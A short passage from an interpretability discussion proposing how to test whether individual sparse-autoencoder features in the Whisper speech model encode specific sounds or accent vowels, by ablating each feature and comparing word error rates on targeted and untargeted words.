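Researchers can also check whether turning down a single feature changes the words it should. For a "th" feature, they could compare words such as "thin" and "then" with equally common words that lack the sound. If turning the feature down caused errors in 60% of the "th" words and 5% of the others, that would be strong evidence that Whisper uses it for "th". If it caused errors in 50% of the others, that would suggest a general loss of accuracy.

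The same approach could be used for accents. Parekh and Bourrel and colleagues edited accent directions with little effect on average WER, but these were dense directions, not SAE features. Average WER may also be too coarse to show the effect. If a feature represents how Welsh speakers pronounce one vowel, changing it should mainly affect words with that vowel.
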